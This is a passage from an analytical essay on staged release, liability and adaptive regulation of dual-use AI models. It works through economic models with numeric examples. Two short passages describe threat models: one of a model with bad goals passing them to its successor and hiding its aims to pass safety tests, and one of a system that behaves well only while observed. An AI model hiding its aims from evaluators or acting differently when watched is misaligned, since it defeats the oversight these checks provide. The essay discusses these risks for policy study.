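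A head start achieves little if defenders don't use it well. The defender in *The Oracle's Gambit* always does its best, but a real firm may skimp on repairs if other people bear most of the harm from a breach. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models this problem. A bank and an attacker both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs to find only one. Liability determines how much of the harm the bank pays for.

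Gans finds that partial liability can be better than full liability, even though full liability would make the bank count all the harm. This is because an attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws quickly will hurry to use them first. In a made-up example of this, a breach does harm of 100, and the bank can spend either 5 or 12 on repairs.

| Bank's spending | Chance of a breach if the attacker takes its time | Chance of a breach if the attacker hurries |
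|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 28% |
| 12 | 8% | 15% |

If the bank has to pay half the harm, it does better by spending 5, whatever the attacker does. The attacker expects few repairs and takes its time, so the total cost to society is 5 + 20 = 25. If the bank has to pay all the harm, it spends 12. The attacker hurries, and the total is 12 + 15 = 27. Full liability prevents some breaches, but the bank spends an extra 7 to reduce the harm by 5.

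A window of early access for defenders changes this because an attacker cannot rush an attack without the model. If the bank can finish its repairs before the attacker gets access, the first column of chances applies, and full liability costs 12 + 8 = 20, while half liability still costs 25. This is why Gans finds that the best level of liability stays the same or rises as the window lengthens, and that full liability is best if the window is long enough.

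The window also delays everyone else's access to the model, and the best policy depends on how much society loses from that delay. In the example, a long window with full liability is best if the loss is less than 5. If the loss is greater, immediate release with half liability is better. The model should stay private if, even after the bank has prepared, general access is worth less than the resulting cost of repairs and breaches. Gans also finds intermediate cases in which the best policy combines a short window with partial liability.

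When AI makes both sides better at searching for flaws, staged access becomes the best policy in more circumstances, but the best head start for defenders is not necessarily longer, perhaps because they also finish sooner. These results apply to a bank that starts with few flaws for an attacker to find, and may not hold for a hospital running 20-year-old software.

### How long a window can last

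A developer can keep its own model from attackers, but it cannot stop others from building an equally good one. The most obvious limit is the progress of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, so that an attacker can remove whatever safeguards they have. Several groups have measured how far these models trail the best closed ones:

- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, put the gap in cybersecurity at 4 to 7 months in the summer of 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.
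- In October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gave a figure of 6 to 7 months for the research group Epoch AI.
- On December 3, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind in general capability. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The cybersecurity figures matter more here, because a model can be strong in general but weaker at finding security flaws. A 24-week window fits within Barry's estimate of 26 to 30 weeks but exceeds Raschka's 93 days, or about 13 weeks. If attackers could download a model as good as Mythos after 13 weeks, a laboratory that waited 24 would give up 11 weeks of general release for no benefit.

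With the success rates above, defenders who have Mythos need about 10 weeks to patch a single flaw, and it takes 9 more for every user to install the patch. A gap of 6 months would be long enough for these 19 weeks, but a gap of 4 months would be slightly too short. Restricting access therefore still seems to matter, although *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that it no longer makes much difference. However, a developer that also delays defenders' access while it decides what to do may use up a large part of the gap.

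The length of the defenders' head start also depends on what the developer and its rivals do. Competitors can train their models on the outputs of a public model, so holding a model back may slow them down and lengthen the head start. A rival with a closed model could end it much sooner by releasing that model to everyone. When Mythos appeared, the strongest rival model, GPT-5.5, was well behind, scoring 40.7 to Mythos's 57.2 on a test of whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. The next developer to restrict a model may not have such a lead.

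A developer can also preserve some of the defenders' advantage after the early-access window ends by releasing a public version that refuses dangerous requests and giving verified defenders a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's three tiers work roughly this way. *The Oracle's Gambit* assumes that attackers get full access when the window closes, so its formal model probably understates what a laboratory could achieve with good safeguards.

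### What people outside lose

The simplest objection to a window is that it leaves out most defenders. When OpenAI announced the limited release of GPT-5.6, it complained that this kind of government process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, among others, and should not become the norm. OpenAI had a commercial interest in saying so, but a list of 20 partners does exclude nearly every hospital, small software firm and independent researcher. Access also varies by country. Every Glasswing launch partner is headquartered in the United States, and Mosk concludes that the programme made software security more unequal between countries.

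*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the AI Futures Project, argues more broadly that delaying a model's public release is risky. A company that holds a model back usually keeps using it internally, perhaps to build the next one. Delay then widens the gap between the AI that insiders have and the AI that everyone else knows about. A few executives and officials gain power over the rest of society, and the public finds out late how capable AI has become. Outside safety researchers also lose the chance to study and work with the best systems.

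The post also argues that checks before public release may come too late to prevent an AI takeover. If a model with bad goals does the research that produces its successor, it can pass those goals on before anyone outside the company sees either system. By the time a model capable of taking over is ready for release, it may be able to pass the safety tests while hiding its aims. Restricting public access does not address this unless it also slows development and internal use. The post also claims that giving the model to a few partners, as in Project Glasswing, brings only a small part of the benefit of a public release, because most people still cannot see what the model does.

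The author is tentative, but thinks delay probably reduces deliberate misuse in the short term. The effect over several years is less clear, since a long delay can end in a sudden jump in what the public can use. The author suggests that the biggest argument for delay may be that public models help other companies catch up, which speeds up the race. The author also warns that making developers liable for harm could delay public release without affecting internal use. Gans's proposal largely avoids this problem by making the owner of the flawed software liable.

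The strength of the case against delay depends on the danger. A software patch keeps working after defenders' exclusive access ends, so a few months of that access can have a lasting benefit. Dangerous biological knowledge is different, because no one can fix the human body's vulnerabilities in 24 weeks. The post suggests that refusing dangerous requests may work better in biology, since it would hinder fewer defenders than in cybersecurity.

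Protecting software does not have to conflict with limiting insiders' power. For models that can do most AI research themselves, the post recommends public release before the company uses them in its own research. A company could instead give defenders a head start and keep the model out of its own research for the same period. The 60- to 90-day wait in Amodei's proposed law could serve as this period, and it would be long enough for some of the repairs.

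## Rules that make a developer deploy in stages

OpenAI and Anthropic staged their releases by choice or at a government's request. A government could instead require every developer to deploy in stages while the harms of a new system are still unknown. How slow the stages should be depends partly on how people learn about the harms.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose sectors can switch, one at a time, to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. If the new technology is harmful, a disaster will reveal this at a random time, and some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. The disaster is a lasting harm that society survives, such as mass unemployment.

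Write μ for the chance that the technology is harmful and λ for the yearly hazard of the disaster if it is. Each year without a disaster is good news, so μ falls:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

This news arrives equally fast however many sectors have switched, so a planner can learn just by waiting. In the simplest case, a sector should switch once

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

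Q_O and Q_N are the sector's yearly output with the old and new technology, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. After a disaster, the sector has probability η of being stuck with the new technology and suffering harm of δ times its output. The left side is the extra output this year. The right side is the chance of getting stuck with a harmful technology this year, times everything the sector would then lose.

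In the paper's example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5%, η is one half, ρ is 4% and δ runs from 1 to 5 across sectors. The old technology grows by 2% a year. The formula gives these shares of sectors that should have switched:

| Years | Chance of harm | New technology grows 2.6% | New technology grows 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
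| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption should start slowly and speed up as the planner becomes more confident. Surprisingly, the faster-growing technology should take about 16 years longer to reach every sector, because the harm grows with the technology and never ends. A net harm that starts at 1 a year adds up to 71 after discounting if it grows by 2.6% a year, and to 500 if it grows by 3.8%.

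The result holds only if the harm is greater than the technology's output. If the harm is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate, so with a 4% discount rate it cannot represent the 10% growth that Jones considers.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) questions the assumption that waiting is enough to learn about a technology's harms. For example, a laboratory test may not show how a new social media algorithm changes people's behaviour once millions use it. In Gans's main model, which has two periods, the probability that a harmful technology's harms are discovered in the first period equals the share of people using it, so nothing is learned if nobody uses it.

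Suppose the technology is worth 10 per period if everyone uses it, does 30 in damage per period if it is harmful, and has a 40% chance of being harmful. The two periods count equally. One period of full use then loses 2 on average (10 − 0.4 × 30). If use is reversible, the planner should still release the technology to everyone at once. Full use reveals whether the technology is safe, and the planner keeps it only if it is. The second period is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, for a total of 4. If use is permanent, a full release loses 2 in each period, and even the best partial release loses about 0.9, so the planner should never release the technology.

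The next table adds a case with a lower chance of harm, and another in which laboratory tests catch 80% of harmful technologies during the first period without anyone using them.

| Chance of harm | How people learn | Best first step if use is reversible | Best first step if use is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Only by use | Release to everyone | Release to 58% |
| 30% | By laboratory tests | Release to everyone | Wait |
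| 40% | Only by use | Release to everyone | Never release |
| 40% | By laboratory tests | Wait | Wait |

These answers correct some slips in the 2024 conference version of Gans's paper, which doesn't compare a partial release with never releasing and so would recommend a partial release in the third row, where never releasing is better. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary for general readers, says the precautionary argument is "turned on its head" when only real use reveals harm. That is too strong, because caution can still be justified when a release can't be undone, as the last column shows. In this example, being able to withdraw a system is worth up to 4 to a planner when the chance of harm is 40%.

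### When the developer worries less than society

A planner counts all the harm, whereas firms may count only part of it. In an example from Acemoglu and Lensman with 2.6% growth, this makes firms adopt the technology everywhere after about 31 years instead of 43. The standard remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges firms for the harm they would otherwise ignore. If a firm counts harm of only γ times output, the right yearly tax is

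μλη(δ − γ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)

In a sector where δ is 4 and γ is 2, the tax starts at 71% of the new technology's output and falls to 30% after 20 years without a disaster. A single rate for all sectors would delay adoption without changing which sectors adopt first. If the most harmful uses are also the most profitable, it may be better for a regulator to ban them until the technology has proved fairly safe.

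This tax works only if firms agree with the regulator about the chance of harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, drop that assumption. Their developer is at least as optimistic as society, and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic. The developer can first release its system to a limited number of users. A trial on a share n of the population produces useful information with probability

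π(n) = (n/κ)^a if n is below κ, and 1 otherwise

Here κ is the smallest trial that is certain to be informative, and a, between 0 and 1, determines how much a small trial can reveal. If a is close to 0, a trial with a handful of users is almost certain to be informative. If a were 1 and κ were the whole population, the chance of learning would equal the share of users, much as in Gans's model.

Suppose κ is 50% and a is 0.5. The system is worth 40 per period if everyone uses it, and it does damage of 180 per period if it is harmful, which society thinks is 50% likely. A trial on a share n then costs society 50n on average. An informative trial is worth 20, because society keeps the system only if it is safe (0.5 × 40). The best trial maximises

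20π(n) − 50n

which gives n = 8%. This trial has a 40% chance of being informative and a net value of 4.

Now suppose the developer receives the full value of its system from users but has to pay for any damage afterwards. How many people it includes in the first release depends on its own estimate of the danger:

| Developer's estimate of the chance of harm | First release | Value to society |
|---|---|---|
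| 50% | 8% | 4 |
| 40% | 28% | 0.9 |
| 30% | 50% | −5 |
| 20% | Everyone | −30 |

A tax on realised harm fails because an optimistic developer doesn't expect to pay much of it. The regulator could instead charge in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. A developer whose estimate is 20% would then test on about 20% of people, which is better but still too many, because the developer overestimates the chance that the trial will end in approval. An extra charge could reduce this to 8%, but would make a developer that agrees with society's estimate test on only 3%. The regulator would have to set a different tax for each belief, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

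Guerreiro and colleagues show that a two-stage rule avoids this problem. In the first stage, the regulator allows a full release if the expected harm is low enough and otherwise limits the developer to a trial, here on 8% of people. In the second, the regulator uses the trial results to decide whether to approve the system for everyone or make the developer withdraw it. The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs, because every developer at least as optimistic as society wants to release to 8% or more and so runs the trial on the full 8%.

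The advantage comes from fixing a quantity, and an unusual enough tax could do the same, such as one that takes all revenue from any release that is not exactly the right size. In 1974, Martin Weitzman compared price and quantity rules for firms that know their own costs better than the regulator does. Here the difficulty is that the regulator and the developer disagree about the harm.

"Optimal" here means optimal given the regulator's beliefs. If the developer in the last row of the table is right about the 20% chance, an immediate release is worth 36 and the two-stage rule only about 13. The rule stops an optimistic developer from imposing its beliefs on everyone, but it also binds the developer when the regulator is wrong.

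Regulators already use rules of this kind. A regulatory sandbox lets firms try a new product on a limited number of customers under supervision. Britain's financial regulator introduced one in 2015, and more than 50 others followed. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI, while the United States relies more on liability after harm occurs.

### A cap that moves with the evidence

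The two-stage rule has only one trial, and the regulator has to know how informative trials are. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* drops both restrictions. In its model, the developer learns both by scaling up and by waiting, and every step up is permanent. The regulator sees some of the evidence but doesn't know what else the developer might learn, or exactly what the developer wants.

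They therefore judge a rule by its worst case. For each rule, they find the private information and preferences that would leave society worst off, and they look for the rule that makes this worst outcome as good as possible:

max over rules of [min over what the developer learns and wants of E Σ β^(t−1) v(θ, ℓ_t)]

The sum runs over dates t, E is the average over what might happen, and β is the discount factor. Society's payoff v depends on the technology's level, ℓ_t, and on whether the technology is good or bad, θ. The developer has different payoffs from society, but it never benefits from harm.

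Their first theorem is that an adaptive speed limit gives the best guarantee. The regulator works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology directly and had only its own evidence, then uses that path as a cap. The developer pays no tax below the cap and may never exceed it. The cap moves as the regulator's evidence changes.

A small grid shows how this works. There are three dates and three levels (no use, limited use and full use), and the technology has a 40% chance of being harmful. Society's payoffs at each date are:

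| | Good technology | Harmful technology |
|---|---|---|
| Limited use | 2 | −2 |
| Full use | 10 | −20 |

Once the technology is in limited use, a public test on date 2 exposes half of harmful technologies. By date 3, side effects have exposed 60% of those that passed. The regulator's cap, with no discounting, is:

| | Date 1 | Date 2 | Date 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm if all evidence is clean | 40% | 25% | 12% |
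| Cap | Limited use | Limited use | Full use if the evidence is clean |

On date 2, after a clean test, full use is worth 2.5 for that date alone and limited use is worth 1. But full use is irreversible. Over the last two dates, moving to it immediately is worth 5 and waiting to see the side effects is worth 6.2, so the cap stays where it is.

Suppose the developer bears 60% of the harm, gets all the benefit and knows no more than the regulator. Without a cap, it would move to full use on date 2, and society would get 3.6 on average over the three dates. The cap raises this to about 4.6.

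Suppose a developer knows more than the public evidence shows. It starts limited use on date 1, and the cap keeps it there on date 2. By date 3 the public evidence shows no problems, so the cap rises to full use. But the developer's engineers have found a fault, and the developer now thinks the chance of harm is 50%. Full use would be worth −1 to the developer and limited use 0.4, so it stays at limited use. If society knew about the fault, it would value full use at −5 and limited use at 0. Staying at limited use therefore gains society 5, compared with 1.4 for the developer.

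No rule can guarantee more than direct control by the regulator, because the developer might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. Under the cap, society does at least as well on average as under direct control, because the developer goes slower than the cap only when it expects to gain from doing so. Since the developer tolerates more risk than society does, society gains in those cases too. In their proof, Koh and Sanguanmoo work backwards from the last date to show that this still holds when slowing down today also preserves the option of stopping tomorrow.

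The cap doesn't always make the developer use its private information well. If the fault raised its estimate of the chance of harm to 35%, it would move to full use, although society would prefer limited use above 31%. A tax of 2.2 on the final step would stop it, but that tax is right only for a developer that bears 60% of the harm. A developer that bore none would pay the tax and expand even at a 72% chance of harm. If a developer had only a tenth of society's gains and losses, it would refuse to pay even if it was sure the technology was safe. Whether a cap is better than a tax therefore depends on how much the regulator knows about the developer and how much it cares about the worst case compared with ordinary ones.

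*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), which uses a simpler model with no separate role for time, shows that there is no limit to how much society can lose under a tax. As a developer scales up without any disaster, it can become just optimistic enough at each step to pay the tax and continue, even though a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. A hard cap stops the developer whatever it has come to believe.

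### Why a regulator would keep to the cap

*Technology Speed Limits* proves in a second theorem that, when the technology has finitely many levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best worst-case guarantee. Whatever happens, the regulator will never find a replacement that does at least as well in every case and better in some. Rules that differ only in payments that don't affect anyone's choices count as the same rule.

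Other rules have the same guarantee when the regulator announces them. For example, the regulator could add a bonus of 2 for reaching full use on date 3. The developer that had found the fault would then expand, because the bonus is larger than the 1.4 it gains by holding back, and society would lose 5. The regulator would therefore do better to cancel the bonus when date 3 came. The proof removes such bonuses one at a time, starting from the last date and the highest level, until only the cap remains.

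This credibility is fairly narrow because the theorem assumes that the regulator keeps pursuing society's interest. It does not cover a new government with different aims or a regulator that gives in to lobbying. Keeping the option to revise a rule is also not always best. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study activities that are costly to undo and whose effects become clear only after they begin. They identify conditions under which a regulator should promise never to re-evaluate its approval.

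### Regulators who see too little

A regulator can enforce a cap only on something it can measure. It can count licences or users fairly easily, but it may not be able to tell how capable a system is. A limit on users also leaves the developer free to use the system internally, so the two-stage rule would do little about an accident inside the company.

If the regulator in the grid example could not interpret either piece of evidence, it would keep the cap at limited use on all three dates, and the guarantee would fall from about 4.6 to 1.2. Even a developer that knew its technology was safe would have to stay at limited use. So the formal case for adaptive caps is also a case for paying for expert regulators. *Regulatory Uncertainty and FinTech Innovation* (Campello, Cong and Dietrich, 2025) finds, in a model of financial technology, that the rate of innovation depends on the regulator's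 budget and skill.

Even an expert regulator learns little if small trials don't reveal the harm. In the two-stage example, suppose only a release to everyone is certain to be informative (κ is 100% instead of 50%). The best trial shrinks from 8% of people to 4%, and its chance of being informative falls from 40% to 20%. If *a* were also 1, no trial would be worth running. So requiring a longer or larger trial is not always the right response to harms that are hard to detect.

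Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that everyone knows whether a trial was informative. In practice, an uninformative trial can look like a successful one. If a system seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has a 90% chance of finding nothing. A system that behaved well only while observed could pass a trial of any size. The second-stage decision should therefore depend on how likely the trial was to find the harm, as well as whether it found any.

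### First steps that nobody can undo

Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight. The regulator then allows systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and bans the rest. This treatment leaves out the reason for a trial, that society can still stop the system from spreading. In Gans's example with a 30% chance of harm, the planner should release the system permanently to 58% of people and let the rest wait for the results.

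*Technology Speed Limits* handles this better because every step in it is permanent. But society can learn from use under a cap only if it can survive the first step. If a harmful technology in the grid example did damage of 100 at each date even in limited use, the cap would stay at no use, and the regulator would never learn whether the technology was safe, because the evidence appears only with use. The regulator could then allow use only after getting evidence that doesn't require deployment, such as laboratory tests, or after safety work reduced the danger. In an extension, Koh and Sanguanmoo allow a harmful technology to become safe over time as people develop protections, and an adaptive cap is still the best rule.

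### Firms that cannot pay and firms with rivals

Liability for past harm is weaker when the damage exceeds what a firm can pay. In the two-stage example, suppose the developer agrees with society that the chance of harm is 50%, but can never pay more than its revenue. If the system is harmful, the developer loses its 40 in revenue instead of paying 180, and if the system is safe, it keeps the 40. It therefore expects to gain 20 from a full release and skips the trial, although society loses 30.

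Charging in advance helps only partly. If the charge is capped at the developer's revenue, a trial costs the developer nothing, so it tests on at least half the population instead of 8%. The two-stage rule still works because it doesn't depend on payment. Compulsory insurance could also help, but Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from their corporate policies.

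Both the two-stage rule and the speed limit assume a single developer. A firm that fears its rivals may go straight to the cap regardless of what its own engineers have found. In the grid example, society would still get the guaranteed 4.6, because the cap is set without relying on the developer's private knowledge, but it would lose the benefit of the developer's caution. A cap on every firm at least stops them from racing beyond it, which a fixed waiting period may not do, but it cannot restrain a rival in another country.

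The regulator also has to limit the total number of people exposed. Suppose five firms with similar systems each run a trial on a different 8% of people, and each trial has an independent 40% chance of showing whether all the systems are safe. The chance that at least one trial gives the answer rises to 92%, but 40% of the population is exposed, and the value to society falls from 4 to −1.6. The regulator would do better to divide the original 8% among the firms or to let one firm run the trial and share the results.

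Sharing may be hard to arrange if firms hold the important evidence. Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, find that competition makes it harder for a regulator to extract what firms know about an innovation's harms. As the number of firms grows, the regulator becomes less likely to approve the innovation. An industry with many developers may therefore need evaluators inside companies, as Amodei proposes, so that the regulator doesn't have to rely on what each firm chooses to tell it.
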